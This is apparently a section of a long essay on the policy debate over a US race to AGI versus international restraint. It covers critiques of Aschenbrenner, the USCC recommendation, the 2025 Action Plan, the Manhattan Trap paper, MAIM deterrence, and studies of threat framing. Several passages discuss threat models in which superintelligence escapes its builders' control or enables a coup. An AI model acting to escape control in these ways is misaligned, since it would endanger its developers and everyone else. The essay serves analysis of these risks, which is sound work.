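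GideonF weakened his case by writing that a victory for national framing is "definitionally" dangerous. He reasoned that Sears had shown that national framing leads to failure, which Sears defines as leaving the danger in place. One commenter replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. GideonF admitted that he had worded the point poorly and called the definition "quite slippery", since he could imagine states acting effectively without ever seeing a danger as a threat to humanity.

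Sears's claim isn't circular if a researcher can tell from speeches and documents which kind of framing prevailed before looking at the outcome. That is hard to do fairly because there are so few cases and their outcomes are well known. A historian who knows that the Baruch Plan failed will easily find national-security memos that seem to explain the failure.

Rivalry may also cause both the national security framing and the failure to cooperate. Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, calls technological competition between great powers a root driver of catastrophic risk, because it leads governments to race for military superiority, become paranoid about each other and build secretive bureaucracies. If so, better wording from experts would change little, because fear of rivals would lead governments both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate. Sears himself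 put rivalry at the centre of his theory and treated the framing as the way it takes effect.

Separating the two would require governments that were equally hostile but described the danger differently. The talks on atomic energy and biological weapons come closest, since the United States and the Soviet Union led both. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, while by 1972 the two countries were close to nuclear parity and relations were improving. Biological weapons were also much less useful to them than nuclear weapons.

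Other scholars explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, treating them as permanent features of life. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, examines how governments adopted the bomb and then became locked into keeping it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for forum readers, stresses that people at the time disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat at all. If that was the main obstacle, the best thing an alignment pessimist can do is show that the danger is real.

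Speaking for humanity also has risks, because a global emergency can justify extraordinary powers just as a national one can. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, asked whether Sears's proposal to make human survival the aim of security policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

Commenters also raised more practical objections. One wrote that he did not understand from the post why it was feasible to treat AI as a threat to all humanity. GideonF replied that the cases showed it had sometimes worked. Another agreed that Aschenbrenner had been wrong to call his conclusion inevitable, but thought that the opposite conclusion was no more certain and that Aschenbrenner was still more likely to be right about what to do. A third, whom the essays had persuaded to favour a national security approach, felt "a little chastened" by the critique but pointed out that GideonF had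 left out Aschenbrenner's belief that a few extra months could be enough to solve alignment. That belief was the alignment pessimists' main target.

### Bensinger and a race that nobody can win

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded in June 2024, soon after the essays appeared. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence was probably five to fifteen years away rather than fifty, and that handling it badly could kill everyone. He also agreed that the companies were not serious about the main risks and urgently needed to guard their secrets. He praised Aschenbrenner for saying this candidly.

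Bensinger rejected the idea that anyone could align superintelligence in the time available, and noted that Aschenbrenner had admitted how weak his alignment plan was. He considered controllable superintelligence far more speculative than superintelligence itself. He accepted that the subject was a national security issue, but compared superintelligence to a doomsday device that kills its builder along with everyone else.

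A government project would not help much if he was right. The government could merge competing companies, keep spies out and pay for more chips, but none of this would supply the missing science. Bensinger gave three reasons for expecting the project to fail:

- It needs major discoveries within a few years, including solutions to problems nobody has noticed yet.
- These discoveries must come from a field that has moved slowly, and in which progress had disappointed forecasters while AI's abilities raced ahead of their expectations.
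- A giant bureaucracy, many of whose staff would have mistaken beliefs about AI, must get a long series of technical decisions exactly right.

He compared this to opening a combination lock with thirty digits. The plan could also fail for a reason unrelated to alignment. If superintelligence turned out to need much less computing power than Aschenbrenner expected, the United States couldn't keep it to itself and would lose its lead.

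Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people until the science was in a radically different state. Until enough governments agreed, they could confine the most advanced development to a few monitored computing centres. The same rules would apply to every country that joined, and no government could exempt itself. Researchers might still rent the chips, but governments would be able to shut everything down later. He thought this much easier than Aschenbrenner's plan because governments ban things all the time, and a ban still works if they overreact a little. He also believed the Chinese leadership had shown little appetite for AGI so far and might be more afraid than eager if a race began.

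One commenter answered that a plan whose first step is to get everyone to agree is usually terrible, and that a campaign for a ban would use up effort that could have made a government project safer. The commenter thought the choice depended on how likely doom was anyway, and that Aschenbrenner's plan looked better at 5% and Bensinger's at 90%.

Some invented numbers show why. Let *q* be the chance of a good outcome if people support a government project from the start. Let *b* be the chance that a campaign for a ban succeeds, and *r* the chance of a good outcome if the campaign fails and the project begins late. The campaign is the better choice when

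*b* + (1 − *b*) × *r* > *q*

which simplifies to *b* > (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If a failed campaign lowers the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points, the commenter's optimist (*q* = 95%, *r* = 90%) needs the campaign to have an even chance of success. The pessimist (*q* = 10%, *r* = 5%) needs a chance of just over 5%. This calculation assumes that a lasting ban is as good as a superintelligence that does what people want, so someone who cares a lot about the benefits of superintelligence would need a higher chance of success.

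The pessimist in this example has less to lose than the optimist by trying for a treaty, though he is no more hopeful about treaties. This is why Aschenbrenner's arguments that governments would cheat, however good, did little to change the minds of people like Bensinger.

### Mowshowitz on what a lead is worth

Zvi Mowshowitz, a longtime AI blogger, analysed the essays claim by claim in *The Leopold Model*. He showed Aschenbrenner a draft and found that they agreed more than he had realized. Aschenbrenner confirmed that he was not saying that winning the race is all that matters. He thought that a close race would almost certainly end badly and that only partial nationalization could prevent one.

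Mowshowitz agreed strongly with "Situational Awareness" about lab security, which he thought needed fixing whatever happened with AGI. He disagreed about alignment, which he called an "impossible-level problem" that developers would have to solve on the first try. He was also less convinced that the race was inevitable. He thought it was "reasonably likely" to be unavoidable if superintelligence came soon, but he called it a choice and warned that believing it was inevitable would be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

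He gave probabilities for the claims but warned that he held them loosely and that readers would find inconsistencies. Several of the probabilities are conditional on other parts of Aschenbrenner's account being right.

| Claim | Mowshowitz's rough probability |
|---|---|
| Alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, though perhaps a very hard one | 20% |
| Developers solve alignment, given several extra years and good conditions | 40% |
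| Developers solve alignment with little time and no solution in hand | 10% |
| China becomes a serious rival without the US stopping for years | 50% |
| The US treats alignment more responsibly than China | 70% |
| The difference is big enough to make the US plausibly "responsible" | 30% |
| A Chinese victory leads to a dystopia where an American one would not | 25% |

By these figures, extra time is worth about 30 percentage points, which is a strong reason to want a lead. But Mowshowitz thought a lead would help only in a narrow range of cases. If alignment is easy, racing for a lead was an unnecessary risk, and if it is too hard, the extra time doesn't save anyone. In between, the project still has to recognize when it is about to build the dangerous system, and then stop. His figures also suggest that he feared a Chinese victory less than Aschenbrenner did, and he said he was more concerned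 about everyone losing.

Mowshowitz thought the disagreement was partly about decision theory. Aschenbrenner mostly reasoned as though a rival's choice were fixed, in which case racing looks best whatever the rival does, and cooperation is impossible. Mowshowitz favoured a theory in which a person asks what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way made the same choice. Two governments that reason alike would then see that they are choosing between both racing and both holding back. This helps only if they do reason alike and can tell that they do. Mowshowitz conceded that good alternatives to Aschenbrenner's plan were hard to find.

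He also saw a possible advantage in nationalization. If alignment turned out to be very hard and governments had taken control, only a few parties would need to agree to stop, and they could enforce the agreement on everyone else.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

By October 2024, Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei were both arguing for an American-led victory. Amodei had proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the same offer. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the idea in *The Hopium Wars*.

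He called the contest a "suicide race". A country can gain by winning an arms race, he argued, but here both sides would be ruined as soon as either one finished, because he thought people were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In his view, most alignment work trained models not to say harmful things but left their goals unchanged, and nobody had published a real plan for controlling AGI, which he expected to combine models, memory and tools.

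One commenter replied that a government may not see the race this way, because a developer who expects to keep AGI safely contained in a laboratory during testing has a reason to build it first. Another thought the deeper disagreement was over whether losing control of AI was more likely than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considered dictatorship far more likely than doom.

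Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. Countries would develop it as fast as they liked, under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. The standards would also restrict the development of potentially uncontrollable systems, and developers could not deploy AGI until they had shown with numbers that it was safe. He noted that regulators already expect jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour.

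He expected each government to adopt standards out of self-interest before any treaty, because an uncontrollable AGI would overthrow it too. The United States and China would then have a reason to align their rules and push other countries to follow. This plan removes the problem of trust only for a government that is convinced it can't control AGI. A government that thought it had a good chance of controlling AGI would see another country's standards as an opportunity to get ahead.

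Tegmark argued that the entente was against American national security interests. Bensinger used similar language, and both wanted governments to hold back. GideonF had allowed for such arguments when he wrote that national securitization leads to acceleration unless people perceive AGI itself as the threat. So an alignment pessimist can talk about national security without encouraging a race, as long as the audience understands that the AI would endanger the country that builds it.

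Tegmark later described a split within the AI safety community, in which one camp considers superintelligence inevitable and so wants to race to it "safely". The disagreement over Aschenbrenner's essays was partly between people who had once seemed to be on the same side.

### The case for talking to security officials

The United States and China would still have been rivals if safety advocates had kept quiet. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips almost two years before *Situational Awareness* came out. Officials who already see AI as a contest will plan for it even if people who understand misalignment don't advise them, and their plans may be worse without that advice.

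Security officials may also be the only people able to act. In the summer of 2024, one of GideonF's commenters wrote that he was "increasingly coming over to Leopold's side". Donald Trump looked likely to be the Republican candidate, and his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to dismiss AI safety as a progressive cause. The commenter thought national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to change this.

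GideonF was also pessimistic about treating AI as a threat to humanity under a second Trump administration, but replied that this was no reason to adopt what he considered one of the worst strategies. He said that Republicans cared about more than national security, and that ordinary regulation, technical standards and company policies did not need an emergency. The commenter asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor humanity-wide action was likely, and said he wanted only to reach out to security officials but expected that this would "more or less inevitably" lead to a government AGI project.

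The pessimists' proposals strengthen the case for talking to these officials. Bensinger's ban depends on monitoring the world's large computing centres, and a government would want its intelligence services to look for hidden ones. GideonF's proposed lasting agreement also needs good surveillance on both sides, with an implied threat of force against a country that cheats. Neither seems workable if people who worry about misalignment refuse to deal with the agencies that do this work.

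One participant in the discussion of Bensinger's reply thought that many policymakers had heard mostly or only about misuse and about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. He wrote that they usually reacted to a dangerous technology by concluding that the United States must get it first. He wanted advocates to explain how AI could escape control and to bring a detailed proposal for an international project, including who would run it, who would pay for it and what would happen when the United States and China disagreed. He did not suggest saying less about misuse. He recommended the Baruch Plan as a source of ideas for the proposal.

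Kannegieter (2024) disputed the essays' dates in *AI Timelines and National Security*. If AGI is unlikely by 2027, the government doesn't need desperate measures to win by then. That argument can persuade officials who don't believe in misalignment, but it loses its force if AGI starts to look close. Bensinger thought superintelligence might well be only five years away, so he needed an argument that would still hold once officials agreed.

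## Late 2024 to 2025: from essays to Manhattan Project proposals

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a commission that advises Congress called for a government programme to win a race to AGI. Congress did not fund one. In 2025 President Trump's administration published a national plan for AI and launched a scientific programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project, though neither had AGI as its goal. Officials did not include misuse among their several reasons for hurrying.

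### The commission's call for an AGI programme

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Its twelve members, from both parties, unanimously approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations. The top recommendation is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. The commission's definition of AGI starts with systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what Aschenbrenner called superintelligence.

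The commissioners proposed that Congress authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. A manufacturer with a DX-rated order for chips or electrical equipment must fill it before it serves other customers. The rating comes from the Defense Production Act, so the commissioners wanted to speed AI companies up with the same law Biden had used a year earlier to make them report on their training runs.

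The USCC's reasons for recommending a Manhattan Project-style AGI program concerned China and national strength. In its chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and benefit economically far into the century. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as calling the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. (Despite that headline, the commission only advises Congress.) Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, reported that the dangers it named were dependence on China for parts and threats to American military superiority. Its recommendation on AGI does not mention terrorists, biological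 weapons or alignment.

The commissioners kept making their case after the report came out. In a February 2025 interview, Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI*, commissioner Michael Kuiken said the United States must be the first mover on AGI. Axios noted that politicians of both parties wanted to outcompete China at a time when neither Congress nor the administration planned much regulation.

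Aschenbrenner may have influenced the commissioners. He had called for a Manhattan Project of this kind, and the contracts they proposed would create the sort of relationship he wanted between the government and the companies. But their recommendation left out most of his plan, including merging the laboratories, moving researchers to a secure site and spending part of the lead on safety. If they got the idea from him, they acted on only the first half of his argument, like the friend in Karnofsky's story.

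There is little evidence, however, that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner. Its recommendation gives no source for the idea. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) presents the recommendation as a sign that the views of Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei were gaining influence in American politics, but bases this on the similarity of the proposals. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, before the essays were published. One witness, whose testimony appears in CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, described China's investment in AI, the institutions behind its commercial development and its rules for the technology. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project were also not new, as Altman had reportedly made one in 2017.

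The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal the day it appeared. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the commissioners were calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The charge has some force, because two countries can be equally advanced in emerging technologies generally without either having a secret AGI programme, and a country can compete strongly in commercial AI without trying to build anything like superintelligence. But the commission's argument for being first does not depend on Chinese plans. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, a government might want to build it even if nobody else were trying.

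### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Trump ordered a national AI plan three days after he took office in January 2025, with the aim of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety. Kevin Frazier, who hosts interviews for the law and national security publication Lawfare, took the speech as an announcement that the United States was racing ahead.

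The White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan recommended more than 90 actions to remove regulation, build data centres and power supplies, and sell American AI to allies. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It presented China as the main competitor, including in the international bodies that set technical rules.

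The plan also treats misuse as a reason for safeguards. It calls for the government to test leading models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also calls for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expected these safeguards from a state worried about bioweapons. The plan's case for speed rests instead on prosperity and power.

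Other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's advice. He wanted to lock down AI secrets, while the plan encouraged companies to release open models that anybody can download, including people in China. The plan did not propose a government AGI project or cite his essays. It did recommend research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which an alignment pessimist would welcome, but it didn't suggest delaying anything until that research succeeded.

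Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, a year after the commission had used the phrase, but the programme was quite different from what the commission had proposed. Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, its scientific data and the work of its national laboratories to train AI models that speed up research in fields including nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. He described a race for global technological dominance, but the programme was meant to apply AI to science, and companies remained free to build their own models.

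| Initiative | Misuse | China | Economic gain | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Main reason | Yes | The goal |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A danger that calls for testing and screening | Main competitor | Main reason, together with military strength | Not a goal |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Not a reason for the programme | A global race is the background | Yes, through scientific progress | Not a goal |

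People who feared that misuse warnings would produce a crash programme would have expected officials to cite terrorists or bioweapons when they called for speed, but in these three cases officials cited neither. Their public reasons may not have been their real ones, and a classified briefing about bioweapons could have helped convince them that AI is powerful. But if misuse had been their strongest argument, they would have had little reason to hide it, since both parties in Congress feared biological attack.

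### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argued that racing is extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by its supporters are true. One is that artificial superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

They chose superintelligence because the argument doesn't work well for lesser systems. A country might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by inventing it, and if AI improved armies gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. A decisive advantage therefore requires a sudden jump in ability that is large enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

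Like GideonF in his reply to Aschenbrenner, they thought that a rival who expected such a jump might attack first. Chinese or Russian leaders might strike data centres or chip factories with a cyberattack, conventional weapons or even a small nuclear weapon, betting that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman asked what would have to be true for a project to avoid this, and found three possibilities:

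- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then, as GideonF had noted, the United States has little need to hurry.
- The United States keeps its project secret. That would be very hard, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China thinks it is likely enough to win that it doesn't risk a war. But then the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

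This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wanted a long lead so that developers could slow down. A longer American lead gives China more reason to attack. If China can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if it can't, an attack becomes its best remaining option. Moving the project to one isolated site protects it from spies but also makes it easier to destroy. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* makes much the same case about pre-emptive strikes and the limits of secrecy.

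Even without a war, the project could lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is in general, but argued that it is more likely if superintelligence is a decisive weapon, because a sudden jump in ability leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Losing control would also do more damage, because a system that can defeat every army could defeat its owner's too. Alignment pessimists had made similar arguments, but Katzke and Futerman could address readers who cared only about national power.

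The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the project succeeds and ends American democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner had trusted the constitution to prevent this. They replied that a government in a race would build the system quickly and in secret, without the public debate needed to keep it accountable.

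Katzke and Futerman concluded that governments face a trust dilemma, in which everyone prefers that nobody races but nobody wants to be the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

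Their numbers can be used to work out how much trust a government needs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10 × *p*. Racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 2 × *p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

10 × *p* > 2 × *p* + (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 1/9, or about 11%. On these figures a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. This is why they say that methods of checking compliance could be far from perfect.

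The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which they set at 2. If that value is *v*, the condition becomes *p* > 1/(11 − *v*).

| Value of being the only one to race (*v*) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 (the figure Katzke and Futerman use) | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

A leader who is sure that superintelligence would stay under control, that China wouldn't attack and that American courts would survive might put *v* above 10. That leader would face a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would need strong enforcement. So the paper can persuade a government to hold back only if the government takes at least some of the paper's three dangers seriously, as alignment pessimists already do.

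Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If the United States holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Since building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, the United States builds. If it also thought that building carried a 15% chance of a disastrous war, the total risk of building would be about 24%, and it should hold back.

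In this example, if American officials thought there was only a 5% chance that China would build superintelligence, holding back would be safer. A report that persuaded them the chance was 20% would change the decision, even though the technology and its dangers were the same. A warning that terrorists might use a chatbot to make a pathogen would not change their estimate, because it is not about China's intentions.

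Katzke and Futerman were fairly optimistic about verification. They drew on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspections work best when people can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. General AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need very large data centres that satellites can see, and because nobody yet depends on superintelligence. A country could also keep its military computing away from the sites that inspectors visit.

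They conceded that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but they expected enforcement to matter less than he did. They thought that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of war might be enough to deter cheating. That seems optimistic, since the leaders must also agree about the danger.

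Katzke and Futerman appealed only to each country's wish to survive, so their argument didn't require governments to put humanity first, as Sears had hoped they would. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### A misuse warning that opposes a crash programme

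Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2025 he wrote about AI as a national security problem with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), warned that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. It did not call for a crash programme, which is some evidence against the view that alarm about misuse naturally leads to one.

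It argues against one. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the countries it was meant to beat. China would notice the huge data centres and, fearing permanent defeat, would try to stop the project. They proposed a strategy with three parts:

- Deterrence. If one country makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
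- Nonproliferation. Governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and requiring safeguards, much as they guard nuclear material.
- Competitiveness. Countries strengthen their economies and armies with AI, for example by making chips at home.

Hendrycks said in his interview with Lawfare that a plan to race ahead of China was not robust, because the United States could not assume that it would have a substantial lead.

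The paper recommends a different response to each kind of bad actor. For terrorists, it recommends controlling chips and model weights, which great powers share an interest in doing, as they did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. For rival states, it recommends deterrence and economic competition. So a person can warn strongly about misuse and national security without recommending a race to superintelligence. This contradicts the strong version of the fear, which holds that "AI could help terrorists" leads almost automatically to "we must build it first."

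It's weaker evidence about how officials react. Hendrycks and his co-authors presented a remedy with the warning and had plenty of room to explain why a crash programme would fail. A minister who hears a two-minute version may remember the virologists and forget the rest. The third part of the strategy could also encourage a slower kind of race, since each country would invest heavily in AI for its economy and army while trying not to alarm the other. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promoted the paper with a statement from a supporter who urged policymakers to adopt it partly to "ensure U.S. leadership".

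Wang is also an awkward advocate against racing. In January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war, and his company sold services to the Pentagon. He could consistently want America to win the economic competition and oppose a secret superintelligence project, but a reader in government might not notice the difference.

Alignment researchers had doubts about the strategy itself. Hendrycks introduced it to them in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, where he wrote that neither voluntary pauses by companies nor attempts to keep governments out could end the competition. One reader gave him "points for creativity" but remained sceptical that the strategy would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites two critics of MAIM. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about the changes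 it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Michael Mazarr wrote a commentary on how to keep the competition for AI advantage stable.

Deterrence requires each side to know which act will bring a response, and to believe that the response will come in time. Neither condition clearly holds for superintelligence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence may look like any other large training run until very late. Progress could also come from better methods, which satellites can't detect. The strategy could even start a conflict if a country mistakes an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and sabotages it.

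Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use the threat of attack to keep the peace, while Katzke and Futerman saw the same threat as a danger to remove through a treaty. One attraction of MAIM for an alignment pessimist is that, unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, it would punish an attempt to build superintelligence in secret. But it would require officials to treat AI data centres as military targets, which is far outside ordinary politics.

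### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts, including *Situational Awareness*, that also help to show whether different ways of describing AI's dangers go with different policies. The researchers searched official websites for government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or new threats, and used CNN and the *New York Times* for the press.

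They then tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They based the first codes on securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. The most common were security (1,367 times), risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575) and regulation (457). Protection appeared 388 times, threat 383, impact 293 and adversary 255.

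The main distinction is between two ways of making AI a security issue. In threat language, a speaker names an enemy and an immediate danger to survival, which justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. In risk language, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm, which justifies precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. In ordinary politics, people manage the issue by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Two of the texts treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics, including a 2024 State Department statement that named no enemy and no danger.

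Biden's 2023 order mainly used risk language, which made up 42.24% of its codes. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* was at the other extreme, with militarization making up 43.7% of its codes, which isn't surprising in a text about the military uses of AI. Scientists' language also varied. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, used risk language about humanity. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction used threat language about humanity, while Aschenbrenner used it about a nation and its allies.

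The counts of codes that appear together bear most directly on the fear about misuse warnings.

| Code | With risk | With threat | With catastrophic | With adversary | With terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Passages in these texts that mention an adversary tend to discuss military uses and almost never regulation, while those that mention catastrophe discuss regulation and never military uses. Too few passages mention terrorism to show a pattern, but they lean neither way. This fits the idea that naming a rival state encourages military thinking, while warning of catastrophe need not.

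However, the counts can't show that the words caused anything. Defence bodies write about adversaries because that is their job, and they would plan for military AI whatever scientists said. The search for government documents also favoured texts that already connected AI with security. Raw totals give the most weight to the longest texts, and most readers of a long report probably see only its summary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the party in power explained the difference, since threat language was more common under Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden, but they had too few texts to tell.

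They recommend risk language because it lets governments take the danger seriously without a permanent sense of emergency, and they think it makes international agreements easier. They also admit that it can make insecurity seem a normal part of life and encourage people to monitor themselves. For misuse, their advice would mean describing the weaknesses that let someone make a pathogen, such as unscreened DNA orders, and saying less about who might do it.

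An experiment could test this advice better than a collection of texts can. Researchers could give randomly chosen people the same facts about AI and biological weapons, naming terrorists as the threat to one group, China to another and nobody to a third. They could then ask each group whether the government should regulate AI, slow it down or build it faster. Any difference between the groups would come from the wording. But a result from the general public might not hold for officials, who hear about AI from many sources and whose jobs already push them towards one answer.

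### Other reasons for a government to race

The continuing expansion of chip restrictions, among other causes, could produce the same policies without misuse warnings. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and each new measure required officials to think about AI as a contest. The commissioners who wanted an AGI programme also asked for more export-control experts and a joint task force to limit China's access to advanced technology. In the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), they asked Congress to consider a single body for export controls and sanctions, because China was systematically evading both.

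Chip controls let a government slow a rival without going faster itself, but they can also persuade the rival that it must build its own chips and models. American policy changed direction several times in 2025. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. These decisions make more sense as trade policy than as preparation for a contest that would decide the next century.

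Companies also had much to gain from talk of a race. Katzke and Futerman cite articles by Sam Altman in July 2024 and Dario Amodei in October 2024, each arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the commission's technology hearing, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. He said that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. In its March 2025 submission to the AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that America would lose the race if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American companies could not.

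Commercial interests can explain why Washington helped private companies instead of taking them over, which fear of misuse can't. A company benefits when officials fear China enough to relax regulation and speed up permits for data centres, but it loses if they become frightened enough to nationalize it. The day after his inauguration, Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of privately funded and controlled data centres.

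DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 probably explains some of the urgency that followed. Within a week, Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day as investors doubted that AI would need so many expensive chips, and Trump had called the model a wake-up call for American industry. But DeepSeek can't have caused the commission's proposal, which came two months earlier. The release made China look closer to catching up, which encourages haste, but it also made a long American lead look less likely, and doubt about such a lead was one of Hendrycks's reasons for opposing a crash programme.

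Misuse did enter the argument about DeepSeek. In February 2025 Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so a listener could easily have taken his warning about bioweapons as support for his warning about a rival. He wanted to slow China down, but a listener could also have concluded that America should speed up.

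## 2024 to 2025: whether the choice of message distorted stated risk rankings

A speaker who expects the word "bioweapons" to make officials think of China has a reason to choose words carefully. People who rely on experts to rank AI's dangers need to know whether that caution has changed the rankings they give.

An alignment pessimist who fears a race might tell a senator that catastrophic misuse has a 1% chance of happening while privately putting it at 10%, which is misstatement. She might give no figure and talk only about misaligned AI, which is omission. Or she might talk only about misaligned AI for so many years that she stops taking misuse seriously, although nobody has given her a new reason to. This self-persuasion is the hardest of the three to detect because her public and private answers agree.

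| Distortion | What the speaker does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | Gives a probability she doesn't hold | She answers the same question differently in private at about the same time |
| Omission | Leaves out a risk she takes seriously | She raises it with colleagues but not with officials, and says their reaction is the reason |
| Self-persuasion | Comes to believe her own emphasis | Her private estimate drifts towards her public message without new evidence or arguments |

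Leaving out a risk misleads people only if they think the speaker is ranking the risks. A briefing on the main dangers of AI misleads people if it leaves out terrorists, but a lecture on misaligned AI can leave them out without misleading anyone.

### What pessimists say about their own messages

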